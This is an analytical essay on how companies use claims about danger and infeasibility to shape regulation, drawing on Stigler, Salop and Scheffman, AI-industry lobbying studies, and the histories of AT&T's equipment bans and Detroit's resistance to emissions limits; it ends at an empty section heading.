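In a research race, the leader can discourage others by proving how far ahead it is. Economists call this *strategic disclosure*. But published results also help the followers. In a race for a prize worth 100, the news might cut a follower's chance of winning from 30% to 15%. If the results also cut its costs from 20 to 12, it still expects to gain 3 and stays in the race. A leader that wants to discourage rivals will therefore prefer evidence that teaches them little, such as a demonstration or a test score with no account of the method.

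### Rules that cost rivals more

A legal barrier can keep out even an entrant that is sure it would succeed. The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain the regulation they live under and that it mainly benefits them. The American oil industry had sought import quotas, which cost consumers $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been just as attractive to it. Stigler's explanation was that refiners would have had to share the cash with every newcomer. He expected any industry with enough political power to try to control entry, and he thought a licence requirement would do this far more effectively than limit pricing, which means keeping prices low to deter entrants. He noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new trunk airline start since the board was created in 1938.

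Stigler's main example was the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads. Comparing 48 states, he found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where railroads carried freight over longer distances and so competed less with trucks, and where more of the roads had a good surface. The limits thus fit both the railroads' interest and a sound public reason for having them, since heavy trucks damage poor roads. But road damage does not explain why Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served one railroad station and only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more, and so competed with the trains.

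An anniversary essay in ProMarket listed overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes economist Sam Peltzman's milder version, in which a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still reduce competition. For example, large drug companies can afford to prove a medicine safe and effective much more easily than small ones can. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make American banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to leave the market.

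*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why a dominant firm may prefer that strategy to a price war. In a price war, the large firm loses money faster than its smaller rival and may never earn it back. Raising rivals' costs is profitable immediately, even if the rivals survive, because they produce less and the market price rises. A mandatory product standard may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

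The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. Let m be the increase in what it costs rivals to make one more unit, k the increase in the dominant firm's average cost, and s the rivals' combined market share. Let e₁ and e₂ be the percentages by which the rivals' supply rises, and customers' demand falls, when the price rises by 1%. Salop and Scheffman's condition for a profitable strategy then becomes:

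m × s·e₁ / (s·e₁ + e₂) > k

If a rule adds 10 to the rivals' cost per unit and 2 to the dominant firm's, and s = 0.4, e₁ = 2 and e₂ = 1, the price rises by about 4.4, which is more than the dominant firm's added cost, so the firm gains. If customers can easily switch to something outside the market, so that e₂ = 5, the price rises by only about 1.4, which is less than the firm's added cost, so the firm loses along with its rivals.

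A fixed compliance cost drives small firms out. In this example, a rule costs every firm $10 million a year, and two firms each keep 15% of their revenue as profit before the rule.

| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Compliance cost as a share of revenue | 0.1% | 20% |
| Profit before the rule | $1.5 billion | $7.5 million |
| Profit after the rule | $1.49 billion | loss of $2.5 million |

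The large firm would not want the rule just to remove this one competitor. Taking over all the competitor's customers would bring in $7.5 million at the same margin, less than the $10 million the rule costs. The rule would be profitable if there were two such competitors, or one that was likely to grow.

If firms below a certain size are exempt, only the large firm in the example pays. But the exemption has to be updated as the technology advances. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a threshold set at today's most advanced models will later cover many more models, including those of smaller firms that may be unable to comply.

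### Bootleggers and Baptists

Companies rarely argue for a rule by saying it will hurt their competitors. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle coined the term "bootleggers and Baptists" for the alliance that often gets such rules passed. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, gained because the legal sellers had to close. The two groups did not need to meet or like each other, and the Baptists gave politicians a reason for the laws that could be stated in public.

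The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, has applied the "bootleggers and Baptists" idea to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists. The comparison explains how a rule can win support, but not whether the Baptists are right about the harm. If they reached their view independently of a company that stands to gain, the company's agreement doesn't weaken their testimony as evidence.

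The allies are likely to disagree about the details of a rule. The Baptists would have welcomed a police crackdown on illegal sellers, which would have ruined the bootleggers. A regulator can use this difference to test a company with a competitive stake, by offering it a version of the rule that protects the public equally well but costs its rivals less. A company worried mainly about the danger should accept that version. One that insists on the costlier version needs to give a reason, as Texas would have needed one for its second railroad station.

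Opponents of regulation form similar alliances. A company that would save money without a rule can oppose it alongside researchers and small developers who sincerely believe it would do harm.

### What AI companies ask for

People who watch frontier labs in Washington and Brussels have more often feared that the labs will press for light regulation than for heavy regulation. If the labs mostly used danger claims to get rid of competitors, one would expect them to press for heavy regulation. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They defined capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence, so a rule can count if it is too weak or too strict.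 Most interviewees feared weak rules or none, and most did not think American AI policy had already been captured.

Only three of the interviews discussed using policy to affect competition, and in two the experts doubted that it was happening. A think-tank executive said that AI developers had yet to commercialise their products successfully, so protecting a market was not yet a goal. An economist said that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run cost a billion dollars. Both reasons have weakened, now that Anthropic has a large business to protect and Kimi K3, a cheaper model, has come close to the best. A former congressional staffer in the same study gave an account much closer to Salop and Scheffman's theory. The staffer said that a large company may want its existing practices written into law because it would then have little more to spend, while its competitors would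 have to spend more to catch up.

The interviewees thought that companies influence policy mainly by setting the agenda (15 interviews) and by advocacy such as private meetings and dinners (13). Nine mentioned that companies manage information, usually by withholding it. Industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. According to Wei and colleagues, many companies that support regulation in public support it much less in private. One congressional staffer said that trade associations generally lobby against any rules for general-purpose AI, so a company can get credit for warning about a risk while its trade association opposes regulation.

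Press coverage also suggests that companies complained about the burden of rules more than they exaggerated danger to get them. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, from the AI Accountability Lab, examined 100 articles published around the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. It found 249 instances of what it classed as capture, and one of the two most common kinds was the use of narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation". The researchers were looking for capture, and journalists had already chosen what to report, so the count cannot show how common capture is.

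Safety language can serve that purpose too. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes how companies present their tests of AI models as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments, but the science of testing as too young to support binding law. OpenAI called evaluation practices "nascent" in 2023 and urged the government to help them mature. In 2024 Anthropic's Amodei wrote of a proposed California law that this immaturity "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Google told the EU in 2021 that methods which leave personal data on users' own devices would make it difficult to show compliance with the draft AI Act's requirements for datasets. All three statements suited the companies, but a test can be useful and still change too quickly to be written into a statute. Yew and Judge say they are not arguing that the safety tools fail. Their evidence shows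 how a company can benefit from the argument, but not why any company made it.

The opposite worry, that AI rules will protect the largest firms, rests more on theory and the history of other technologies. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that when lawmakers write rules for a specific technology, a few well-organised companies get the benefits while the costs are spread thinly over everyone else, so those companies shape the rules. He prefers to rely on general law, such as the law of fraud and liability for harm. Large AI companies that oppose new rules could also use that conclusion. Ball, who is also wary of a central regulator, thinks technology firms in recent decades have been remarkably unlikely to lobby for barriers against competitors.

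Some scholars also fear that companies overwhelm officials with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* by extracting every source cited in 2,664 public comments from 40 US federal proceedings on AI. For comments of the same length, businesses offered less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. This gives little support to the idea that companies capture agencies through public comments alone. But comments are only the visible part of lobbying, and a company's most important evidence may be internal data with no published source to cite. If a company offers neither sources nor data, officials have only its unsupported claims to weigh.

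Campaign money has gone to both sides of the debate over AI regulation. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said it would fund candidates who shared its opposition to "misguided regulatory policy", and one of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study said that many elected officials took this as opposition to any rules for general-purpose AI. In August 2025 the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that started with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

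Anthropic's $20 million donation shows which policies the company wants, but it is not a costly signal that AI is dangerous, because it costs the same whether or not the danger is real. Anthropic is funding one side and OpenAI's president the other, so evidently we can't tell whether a company expects to gain from regulation just from its being a leading lab.

### When exaggerating danger pays

A company that raises an alarm cannot choose the rule that follows. The large firm in the compliance example might gain $40 million a year, after its own costs, from a rule that drives out several small competitors. But the alarm might instead lead the government to hold back every new product, including the large firm's own. Losing three months of sales would cost it $375 million in profit. If the chance of such a hold is above about 10%, the firm is better off keeping quiet.

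Exaggerating the difficulty can also backfire. The entrant that now sees only a 15% chance of success may also conclude that whoever succeeds will have the market almost to itself. If that raises the prize it expects from 100 to 150, its expected gain is 0.15 × 150 − 20 = 2.5, and it invests after all. Even when the incumbent wins over the government, it may not get the rule it wanted. Stigler observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas, for example, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8%.

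Companies have the strongest incentive to exaggerate danger when the likely rule would restrict something only their rivals do. For example, a lab that sells access to closed models loses nothing directly if a government restricts the release of model weights. The incentive is also strong for a company that already meets a proposed standard when its competitors do not, and for one that has fallen behind and would benefit from slowing the leader.

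The incentive to exaggerate is weak when the likely rule exempts small firms or costs firms in proportion to their size, because the claimant then gains little over its competitors. It is also weak when a well-informed rival would lose from the rule and can show that the claim is exaggerated.

The incentive reverses when the claimant's own product is the likeliest target of regulation. A lab with the most capable model would be among the first affected by a rule that delays the release of powerful models, so it gains more by playing the danger down. The same company can have both incentives. Anthropic had an interest in making the danger look large when it warned about its rivals' open-weight models, but in keeping rules light when it argued against prescriptive law in California that would apply to its own. A single discount for "Anthropic's bias" would therefore be wrong for at least one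 of these claims.

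## AT&T on outside equipment and packet switching

For most of the twentieth century, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) ran the main long-distance network in the United States and, through the subsidiaries of its Bell System, most local telephone service. It also made the telephones and rented them to its customers. Outsiders eventually tested AT&T's claims that the equipment other firms wanted to attach to its lines was dangerous and that packet switching, a new way of sending messages, was infeasible.

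### A plastic cup

AT&T's tariffs, the terms of service it filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), barred customers from attaching any device the telephone company had not supplied. One such device was the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that snapped onto the telephone so people nearby could not overhear the speaker. AT&T told users to remove it or risk losing their service, and some distributors stopped selling it.

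*The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States*, by the lawyer Jasper Tran (2019), shows that the small company that made the Hush-A-Phone brought the case itself, with a complaint to the FCC in December 1948. Popular accounts say instead that AT&T sued the company. About 40,000 Hush-A-Phones were in use by early 1950, compared with more than 35 million Bell telephones, so AT&T had almost nothing to lose from this product. It had far more to lose from a precedent, because the same rule kept out other firms' telephones, answering machines and switchboards.

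AT&T alleged two harms. The first was that the cup was clumsy and would more often leave the telephone off the hook, which the FCC dismissed as "largely conjectural". The second was distorted speech. History of Computer Communications, an online history based on interviews by the former investor James Pelkey, paraphrases AT&T as arguing that anyone in the country might get a call from a Hush-A-Phone user and have trouble hearing it. The FCC found the effect negligible in ordinary use, but found that the voice became noticeably fainter and somewhat distorted when the user pressed the cup to the face for privacy. In December 1955, four years after hearing the parties' arguments, it called this a "public detriment" and let the ban stand, although it had also found that the device did not physically impair AT&T's facilities.

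A federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, overturned the decision eleven months later in *Hush-A-Phone Corporation v. United States* (1956). The judges did not dispute the measurements, but pointed out that the distortion affected only the two people on the call. AT&T had also said that customers who wanted privacy could cup a hand around the mouthpiece, which might distort the voice even more. The court held that customers may use their telephones in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

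The judges needed no engineering knowledge to find these faults. They asked who besides the user was worse off, and whether AT&T objected to the same effect when something else caused it. In 1957 the FCC ordered AT&T to allow devices that caused no harm. Tran reports that AT&T revised its tariffs as narrowly as it could and kept its ban on any equipment that connected electrically to the network.

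### The Carterfone and the burden of proof

In 1959 Thomas Carter, a Texan inventor, began selling the Carterfone, which let people talk by telephone to people on two-way radios, such as workers on oil rigs. An operator placed the telephone's handset in a cradle, and the signal passed between the two systems by sound and magnetic induction, without a wire. AT&T told customers that the device was prohibited. Carter sued under antitrust law, and the court sent the technical question to the FCC. According to the economic historian Peter Temin, Bernard Strassburg, who ran the FCC bureau that regulated telephone companies, required AT&T to explain exactly how the device would damage the network.

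AT&T replied that it needed absolute control over the quality, installation and maintenance of every part of the system because it was responsible for keeping the whole system working. It argued that outside equipment would divide that responsibility. Outside equipment would also slow progress, it said, because the makers of attached devices would resist any improvement to the network that made their products obsolete.

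The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) rejected both points. The commissioners saw no more need for a single supplier of telephone equipment than for a single supplier of space probe parts, and they said AT&T could still improve its network and publish new standards for devices to meet. They found the Carterfone harmless and struck down the whole rule. They considered it irrelevant whether AT&T had known the device was harmless, because the company had barred it without regard to its effect. By the odds rule, such a ban is no evidence about whether any particular device is harmful.

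The decision still allowed telephone companies to set reasonable technical standards and to bar devices that caused actual harm, so it did not declare outside equipment safe in general. The FCC's hearing examiner had also found the Carterfone harmless, but he wanted to keep the general ban because he feared "serious harm to the heart of the nation's communications network". The commissioners thought he had no evidence of a substantial risk.

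### Couplers

AT&T's new tariffs, which took effect in January 1969, let customers attach their own equipment, but only through a protective coupler that the telephone company supplied. The telephone company's equipment also had to send the signals that control a call, such as dialling. Telephones rented from AT&T needed no coupler. Higdon (1992), a customer, recalled in *Exactly What Was Carterfone?* that the coupler for a home answering machine cost $100 to install and $5.50 a month. Whatever the exact price, the charge raised the costs of AT&T's rivals because it applied only to other makers' products.

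The US Justice Department asked for a formal investigation of the rule on dialling equipment. The FCC preferred informal technical conferences and asked the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government on scientific questions, to assemble a panel of experts. When the FCC confirmed this choice in *"Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1969), eight months had passed without a conference. Commissioner Nicholas Johnson dissented, arguing that a regulator who is slow to authorise a competitor's innovation helps the established companies by giving them time to adapt.

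### What the Academy accepted as real

The National Academy of Sciences' *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970) concluded that uncontrolled connection would harm the network. Its chapter on transmission describes four ways this could happen. The panel included executives from AT&T and its research arm, Bell Labs, as well as from companies that wanted to connect or sell their own equipment, including a computer maker and Xerox.

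The most serious hazard was electric shock. A faulty device that ran on mains power could put 110 volts on the telephone line. Repair workers handled the wires with bare hands, in cables that held up to 2,700 pairs, and the protectors already on the lines would usually not respond to that voltage. The panel also thought this might be the easiest hazard to guard against, because the voltage would enter at a single point, where the customer's equipment connects to the line.

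A device could also send too strong a signal. Long-distance systems carried many calls through shared amplifiers, and one overpowered signal could add noise to other people's calls or, at worst, cut them off. The panel explained how AT&T had arrived at its limit:

1. The amplifiers gave the clearest sound at an average of 0.025 milliwatts per channel. Above that level, interference between the channels grew quickly.
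2. People take turns speaking and some channels are idle, so each active user could send about 0.05 milliwatts.
3. The signal lost some strength between the local exchange and the point where engineers defined the limit. Allowing for this, the limit at the exchange was about 0.06 milliwatts.

Someone making an ordinary call gains nothing by exceeding this limit, but a computer user who sends data at higher power gets fewer errors while making service worse for other users. AT&T therefore had reason not to rely on customers' goodwill.

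The third danger was cross talk, in which one conversation leaks into another. The two wires of each pair have to stay electrically balanced to prevent it. If equipment grounded one wire in each of two pairs, the leakage between them could rise by as much as 60 decibels, a factor of a million in power. The fault could last a long time because the owner of the faulty device might not notice it.

Finally, a device could set off the network's controls. Nearly all long-distance equipment signaled with a 2,600-hertz tone on the same channel that carried the voice. A device that produced this tone by accident could disconnect a call or cause an incorrect bill.

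AT&T was therefore right that badly made equipment could hurt its workers and disturb other customers, though a plastic cup could not have caused any of the four dangers. But the panel also found that engineers of ordinary competence could specify the dangers precisely enough to prevent them. It judged two safeguards adequate, alone or together: AT&T's couplers, and technical standards with enforced certification of equipment, installation and maintenance. The panel thought the choice between them depended on economic and social questions outside its study. Its findings contradicted AT&T's claim that the system needed the company's absolute control.

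### Certification replaces the coupler

In April 1973 state regulators published a study of 1,523 cases of trouble with customers' own equipment, using data from AT&T. They concluded that such equipment had damaged the quality of service. The states also had a stake, because AT&T's profits from equipment and long-distance calls helped keep local rates low. Five weeks later the FCC reported that the same data showed no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies'. The number of faults in outsiders' devices is weak evidence of added danger unless someone also counts the faults in the incumbent's. However, the comparison did not test direct connection, because the rules at the time required couplers.

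History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE* describes another dispute, in which each side had some evidence for its position. The Phonemate Corporation wanted to sell an answering machine that ran on four batteries, and AT&T insisted on a coupler. The FCC assumed that four batteries could do no harm, but the machine had a design fault and could cause harm in some circumstances. AT&T agreed to supply protective circuitry and Phonemate agreed to build it into every machine, so the danger could be removed without a separate coupler.

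In October 1975 the FCC adopted a registration programme on this principle. Customers could plug in any model that met its technical specifications, and could still use unregistered equipment with a coupler. The rule also covered equipment that telephone companies supplied to their own customers, as the Fourth Circuit explained in *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977). Telephone companies and state regulators challenged the programme in court and lost. An appeal by AT&T led the FCC to postpone from June 1976 to June 1977 the date when manufacturers could supply their own protective circuits.

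The registration rules, known as Part 68, incorporated much of AT&T's engineering. According to the FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68 of the Commission's Rules* (2000), the first version drew largely on the telephone companies' internal standards. It protected the network against four harms: electrical hazards to telephone workers, damage to the companies' equipment, billing errors, and worse service for other people. The last category excluded both parties to the call, so the complaint against the Hush-A-Phone no longer counted as a harm.

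By 2000 the FCC described a competitive market with low prices and new products such as computer modems. It proposed letting industry bodies write the technical standards and approve equipment, and made the change the following year. This suggests that certified devices had not been damaging the network, since the FCC would otherwise have had little reason to relax its control. A more direct test would compare the number of faults before and after registration. The industry still took the original dangers seriously. At public meetings in 1999, telephone companies and equipment makers agreed that networks still needed protection and that few, if any, of the technical requirements were unnecessary.

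### Baran's proposal

While AT&T was defending its ban on attachments, it also had to judge a proposal for a different kind of network. The proposal came from Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation funded by the US Air Force. Baran had concluded that a few well-placed bombs on AT&T's switching centres could disrupt communications throughout the country, and he wanted a system that could survive a nuclear attack.

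His design was a mesh with no centre. Each node would connect to several others, and the network would have about three times the minimum number of links needed to join all the nodes. Each message would be cut into blocks. A node would immediately pass each block to a neighbour, choosing another route if the preferred one was busy or destroyed. The destination would put the blocks back together. Engineers now call this *packet switching*.

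RAND formally recommended the plan to the Air Force in 1965, and a review committee advised going ahead at once. AT&T was the obvious company to build it. Electronic Design's *Paul Baran*, a profile based on Baran's recollections, gives two reasons for AT&T's refusal. The company said first that the system would not work, and then that it would require a complete overhaul of existing networks, whereas AT&T was used to adding to what it had. Baran guessed at a third reason, which AT&T had not given: "And why would they want to set up a competitor to themselves?"

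Baran was speaking decades later, as an inventor whom events had proved right. His earlier interview with Pelkey, in *Paul Baran*, dates from January 1988, more than twenty years after the refusal. Pelkey was a close friend of Baran's, and his venture fund had invested in a company based on one of Baran's inventions. Leonard Kleinrock, another pioneer of computer networks, similarly recalls AT&T arguing that packet switching would not work and that, even if it did, "they wanted nothing to do with it". Kleinrock also had a stake in how people remember the story, but his account makes it less likely that Baran made up the refusal.

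On a mailing list about internet history, Martin (2026, *History of Tier 1 Networks*) corrected Kleinrock's remark, pointing out that Sandy Fraser of Bell Labs had worked on a packet network called Spider in the early 1970s. Spider led to Datakit, which AT&T sold commercially and which stayed in use until the early 2010s. AT&T therefore did not reject packet switching permanently. But its later products are not evidence of what its engineers believed in 1965, because other people had shown that packet switching worked before AT&T built them.

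### Experts in the wrong design

AT&T's engineers could have reached their verdict without thinking about competition. They worked mainly with analog signals, which pick up noise on every link. Baran compared this to copying a copy of a magnetic tape, and said that after about five links people could no longer hear one another. A message crossing his mesh might need many more links, so an analog engineer had good reason to think it would arrive as noise. Baran had tried to make the design work with existing technology, and he admitted that it "wouldn't cut it".

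The solution was to make the whole network digital. A digital node reads each incoming pulse as a one or a zero and sends out a fresh pulse, so noise does not build up from link to link. But AT&T's specialists had little experience with computers, and Baran said they could not imagine switches fast enough to break up a live conversation and route the pieces.

Baran gave about 40 briefings on the idea. In History of Computer Communications' *Paul Baran*, he recalls that many people who knew computers thought it viable, while those who knew only analog transmission had the most difficulty with it. AT&T's managers had both an analog background and a competitive stake, so their rejection does not show which mattered more. Two other groups are more informative. Some scientists at Bell Labs quietly supported Baran even though they worked for AT&T. The Defense Communications Agency had no telephone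 business to protect but was sceptical, and its staff had no computer or digital experience. When the Defense Department put that agency in charge of building the network, Baran recommended shelving the project until a more suitable group could take it on.

If Baran's memory is accurate, people's training predicted their opinion of the design better than their financial interest did. AT&T may still have acted from self-interest. The company also had to decide whether to build the network, and a successful digital system could make its existing equipment obsolete, so it had reason to refuse even if its engineers were wrong.

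Expertise in an older design can lead people to misjudge a new one even when they have no competitive stake, so discounting a claim for the stake does not correct this error. An official who distrusted AT&T and asked the Defense Communications Agency for a neutral opinion would have heard much the same answer. The official needed someone who understood digital computers. Such people may be too optimistic about their own field, so it would also have made sense to ask them how the design dealt with the noise that worried the analog engineers.

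### How long the answers took

The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) built a packet-switched network, the ARPANET. Larry Roberts, who led the project, had read Baran's work and that of Donald Davies, a British scientist who had developed the same idea. The first four nodes were running in December 1969, about four years after RAND's recommendation, and by March 1971 there were 16. The ARPANET linked research computers and was much smaller than the military system Baran had planned, but it refuted the claim that packet switching would not work. It did not refute AT&T's other objection, that adopting the design would mean overhauling the existing telephone network.

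The dispute over attachments took much longer. ARPA could try packet switching without AT&T's agreement that it was feasible. Makers of telephone equipment could not gather evidence as freely, because AT&T could cut off any customer who connected their devices. The maker of the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic cup, waited almost eight years for a court ruling. The Academy's 1970 study removed the technical support for the broader claim that only AT&T's own equipment could protect the network, but couplers remained compulsory for seven more years. Manufacturers could not supply their own protective circuits until June 1977, more than 28 years after the Hush-A-Phone complaint.

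## Car makers on cutting exhaust pollution

American car makers had less control over the evidence than AT&T had. Several large companies competed for the same buyers, and an independent firm could build a pollution-control device and take it to a regulator. Based on Bagwell and Ramey's model, this kind of rivalry should make it hard to sustain a false claim that something is infeasible. But the US Justice Department came to believe that the car makers coordinated through their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association.

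### An agreement to share patents

In the early 1950s the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced Los Angeles smog to hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides, which come largely from cars and react in sunlight. The industry denied that cars contributed to smog until scientists had generally accepted his theory. In 1955 the car makers agreed to share their patents on pollution controls without royalties. Their executives presented this as a public service, arguing that companies would find a solution faster by pooling what they knew.

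Justice Department lawyers who later put the evidence before a grand jury recommended criminal charges in a confidential memorandum. A congressman published it in 1971, and it was reprinted in the U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973). The lawyers alleged that the companies had also agreed to install any new device on the same date and not to compete for publicity about it. Under these agreements, a company that invented a better control would have to share it and wait for the others, so it would have little reason to invent one.

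The government instead filed a civil suit in January 1969. According to the court's opinion in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*, the government charged the association and the four largest car makers with conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls. The parties settled after eight months of negotiation. The consent decree of October 1969 contained no finding or admission of wrongdoing, so no court ever tested the memorandum's conclusions against a defence. The company documents quoted in the memorandum are better evidence than its conclusions, although the prosecutors chose them.

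Some of these documents concern a simple valve that sends fumes from the engine's crankcase back to be burned. Uncontrolled crankcases produced about a fifth to a quarter of a car's hydrocarbon emissions. Vehicles had used such valves since before the Second World War to keep dirt out of the engine, and in the late 1950s General Motors (GM) found that they also cut pollution. The companies fitted them to 1961 models sold in California but didn't fit them elsewhere until the 1963 models. According to the memorandum, GM could have supplied them nationwide for 1962 if the law had required it, so any suggestion that the valve was impractical outside California was false. When someone asked for reasons against supplying them nationwide, a GM engineer remarked that they were "specifically looking for problems that will justify a negative decision".

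The companies also had an ordinary commercial reason to delay. A GM research manager wrote that the only hope of a return on exhaust controls was a law that made them compulsory. Buyers would not pay extra for a device that mostly benefited other people, so even a company that had no agreement with its rivals might have done little.

### Four devices from outside Detroit

California used the independent suppliers to get around this problem. Under state law, exhaust controls would become compulsory on new cars once the state's Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board had approved at least two devices. The board's *Resolutions Index* shows that four pairs of outside companies applied for approval between February and September 1961. In July 1963 the car makers still told visiting board officials that the industry's solution to smog was probably seven to ten years away.

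On 10 March 1964, when approvals looked likely, the car makers' association announced that its members aimed to meet California's exhaust standard on 1967 models. A Ford document quoted in the Justice Department memorandum shows that Ford's management had told its engineers to be ready for the 1966 models, and recommends that 1967 "remain our public posture". Ford was therefore working towards an earlier date than the public one, though it may not have been sure of meeting it.

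The board approved all four outside devices on 17 June 1964. On 12 August, GM, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors told it that most of their 1966 models would comply. The sequence appears in General Motors et al.'s *Separate Appendix to Defendants' Supplemental Memorandum* (1971), a set of documents the car makers compiled for a later lawsuit. The companies kept this promise with their own systems. The board exempted only about 2% of expected sales of 1966 models, for which it found no practical control. The claim that the industry needed until 1967 was therefore false for nearly all its cars.

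Chrysler had been ready before the other car makers. It had developed a package of engine adjustments, including a leaner fuel mixture, and in early 1964 began delivering cars with it to Los Angeles County, which decided to buy Chryslers wherever possible. Its rivals resented this. According to a supplier's report from June 1964, Chrysler said it had engineered the system into all its models. The memorandum says that Chrysler still went along with the others and did not fit the system to its cars generally until the 1966 models. The county's orders show how one company can profit by disproving an industry's claim, and why the others would want an agreement to prevent it.

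The outside devices were less impressive than their approval suggests. The board's staff recommended one of them, a burner made by American Machine and Foundry and Chromalloy, but noted that there was not enough data on its service life beyond 12,000 miles. None of the four went into production for new cars. In September 1965 the board restricted their approvals because a new state law had ruled out compulsory maintenance and the board doubted that the devices would still meet the standard after a year of normal use. J. B. Askew, the board's chairman in 1964, later testified that the car makers' own systems worked better. He also said that the board had been dissatisfied with the outside catalytic devices but approved them to force the industry to act.

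The board thus had its own reason to overstate what was feasible. The Justice Department lawyers doubted that they could prove a boycott of the outside suppliers, because the car makers' systems compared well on performance and cost. The approvals were weak evidence that the outside devices would last on the road, but they still got the car makers to reveal what they could do themselves.

### A standard nobody could yet meet

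The Clean Air Act of 1970 went much further, requiring 1975 models to emit 90% less hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide than the rules allowed in 1970, and 1976 models to emit 90% less nitrogen oxide than the average 1971 car. Such regulation is called *technology-forcing* because it sets a standard that existing products cannot meet, so that companies have to invent ones that can.

At hearings in May 1971 the companies expressed serious doubts about all these limits. They said the nitrogen oxide limit in particular was beyond current knowledge and would require a breakthrough. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was moderately optimistic about the 1975 limits. It reported that the companies had greatly increased their research since the Act passed and had already reached lower emissions in the laboratory.

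The car makers' claims are hard to judge because the law was meant to change the situation they described. In 1971 the companies were right that they did not know how to meet its goal. If legislators had believed that the goal was out of reach and dropped the rule, the companies would have had little reason to do the research, and the claim would have continued to look true.

The Act let the EPA postpone the 1975 limits by one year if a company showed that the technology was not available. Volvo, Chrysler, Ford, GM and the truck maker International Harvester applied in the spring of 1972. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, refused in May. No company had yet run a car for the required 50,000 miles within the limits, but he thought there was enough time left. The American applicants went to court, and Ruckelshaus had to decide again in April 1973 after more than two weeks of new hearings.

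All the car makers told him that catalytic converters, which burn off pollutants as exhaust passes over a catalyst, were not yet good enough to meet the limits. They made several claims, some backed by much better evidence than others.

The car makers' broadest claim was that the technology did not work. GM's own tests were evidence against this. Six cars from its latest test fleet had completed 50,000 miles. Three still met the limits at the end, and two more almost did. Ruckelshaus found that models accounting for 66% of sales would almost certainly pass the certification tests, but he was less sure of the rest.

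Chrysler claimed that converters would fail on the road, and reported failure rates of up to 40% in its tests. Those rates depended largely on what counted as a failure. The companies often counted any physical damage, but the EPA compared five melted or cracked Ford catalysts with fourteen intact ones and found no statistically significant difference in how well they worked. One badly melted Chrysler catalyst still removed 70% of the hydrocarbons and 90% of the carbon monoxide. Chrysler's tests also deliberately overstressed the engine. Components had failed about ten times as often in such tests as in ordinary driving, so the 40% figure was a poor forecast of failures on the road, though it may have been accurate for the tests.

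The best-supported claim was about mass production. If every new car needed a converter, suppliers would have to make more than ten million in the first year, and neither they nor the car makers had experience making them on that scale. GM said it had cut short its usual testing of new machinery and expected serious problems it could not yet name. Ruckelshaus wrote that he might well have discounted this if only car makers had said it, since they had "an obvious interest in painting a dark picture". But two suppliers of catalyst parts, Walker Manufacturing and W. R. Grace, gave similar warnings, and the four others who testified did not dispute that there might be problems. Ruckelshaus gave the suppliers' evidence weight because they would lose sales if there were a delay.

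This is how a statement against interest should work, except that Walker also sold mufflers to the car makers. One of its managers had told the grand jury that Walker worked on pollution control partly to protect this business. A supplier that depends on its customers may not want to contradict them in public, so Walker's warning deserved somewhat less weight than one from a company with nothing else to sell them.

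### Honda's engine

The companies also said that they could not switch to a different kind of engine in time. Honda had developed one, the CVCC, which burns a small amount of rich fuel mixture to ignite a much leaner one. This *stratified charge* produces less pollution, so the engine needed no catalyst. In February 1973 the National Academy of Sciences, in a feasibility study called for by the Act, rated this type of engine above catalyst systems but doubted that companies could build it in very large numbers by 1976. Ruckelshaus agreed that stratified-charge, rotary and light diesel engines could all meet the 1975 limits, and that the industry could build only enough of them by then to meet a fraction of demand.

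Honda therefore refuted the claim that nobody could meet the standard, but not the claim that Detroit couldn't convert its factories in two years. Honda's cars were also small. The limits allowed the same number of grams per mile for cars of every size, and heavy cars burn more fuel per mile, so a maker of large cars could truthfully say that its task was harder. It had no grounds to claim that the task was impossible for anything bigger than a Honda, though, because the models Ruckelshaus expected to pass made up 66% of sales and must have included many larger cars.

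### Who had to prove feasibility

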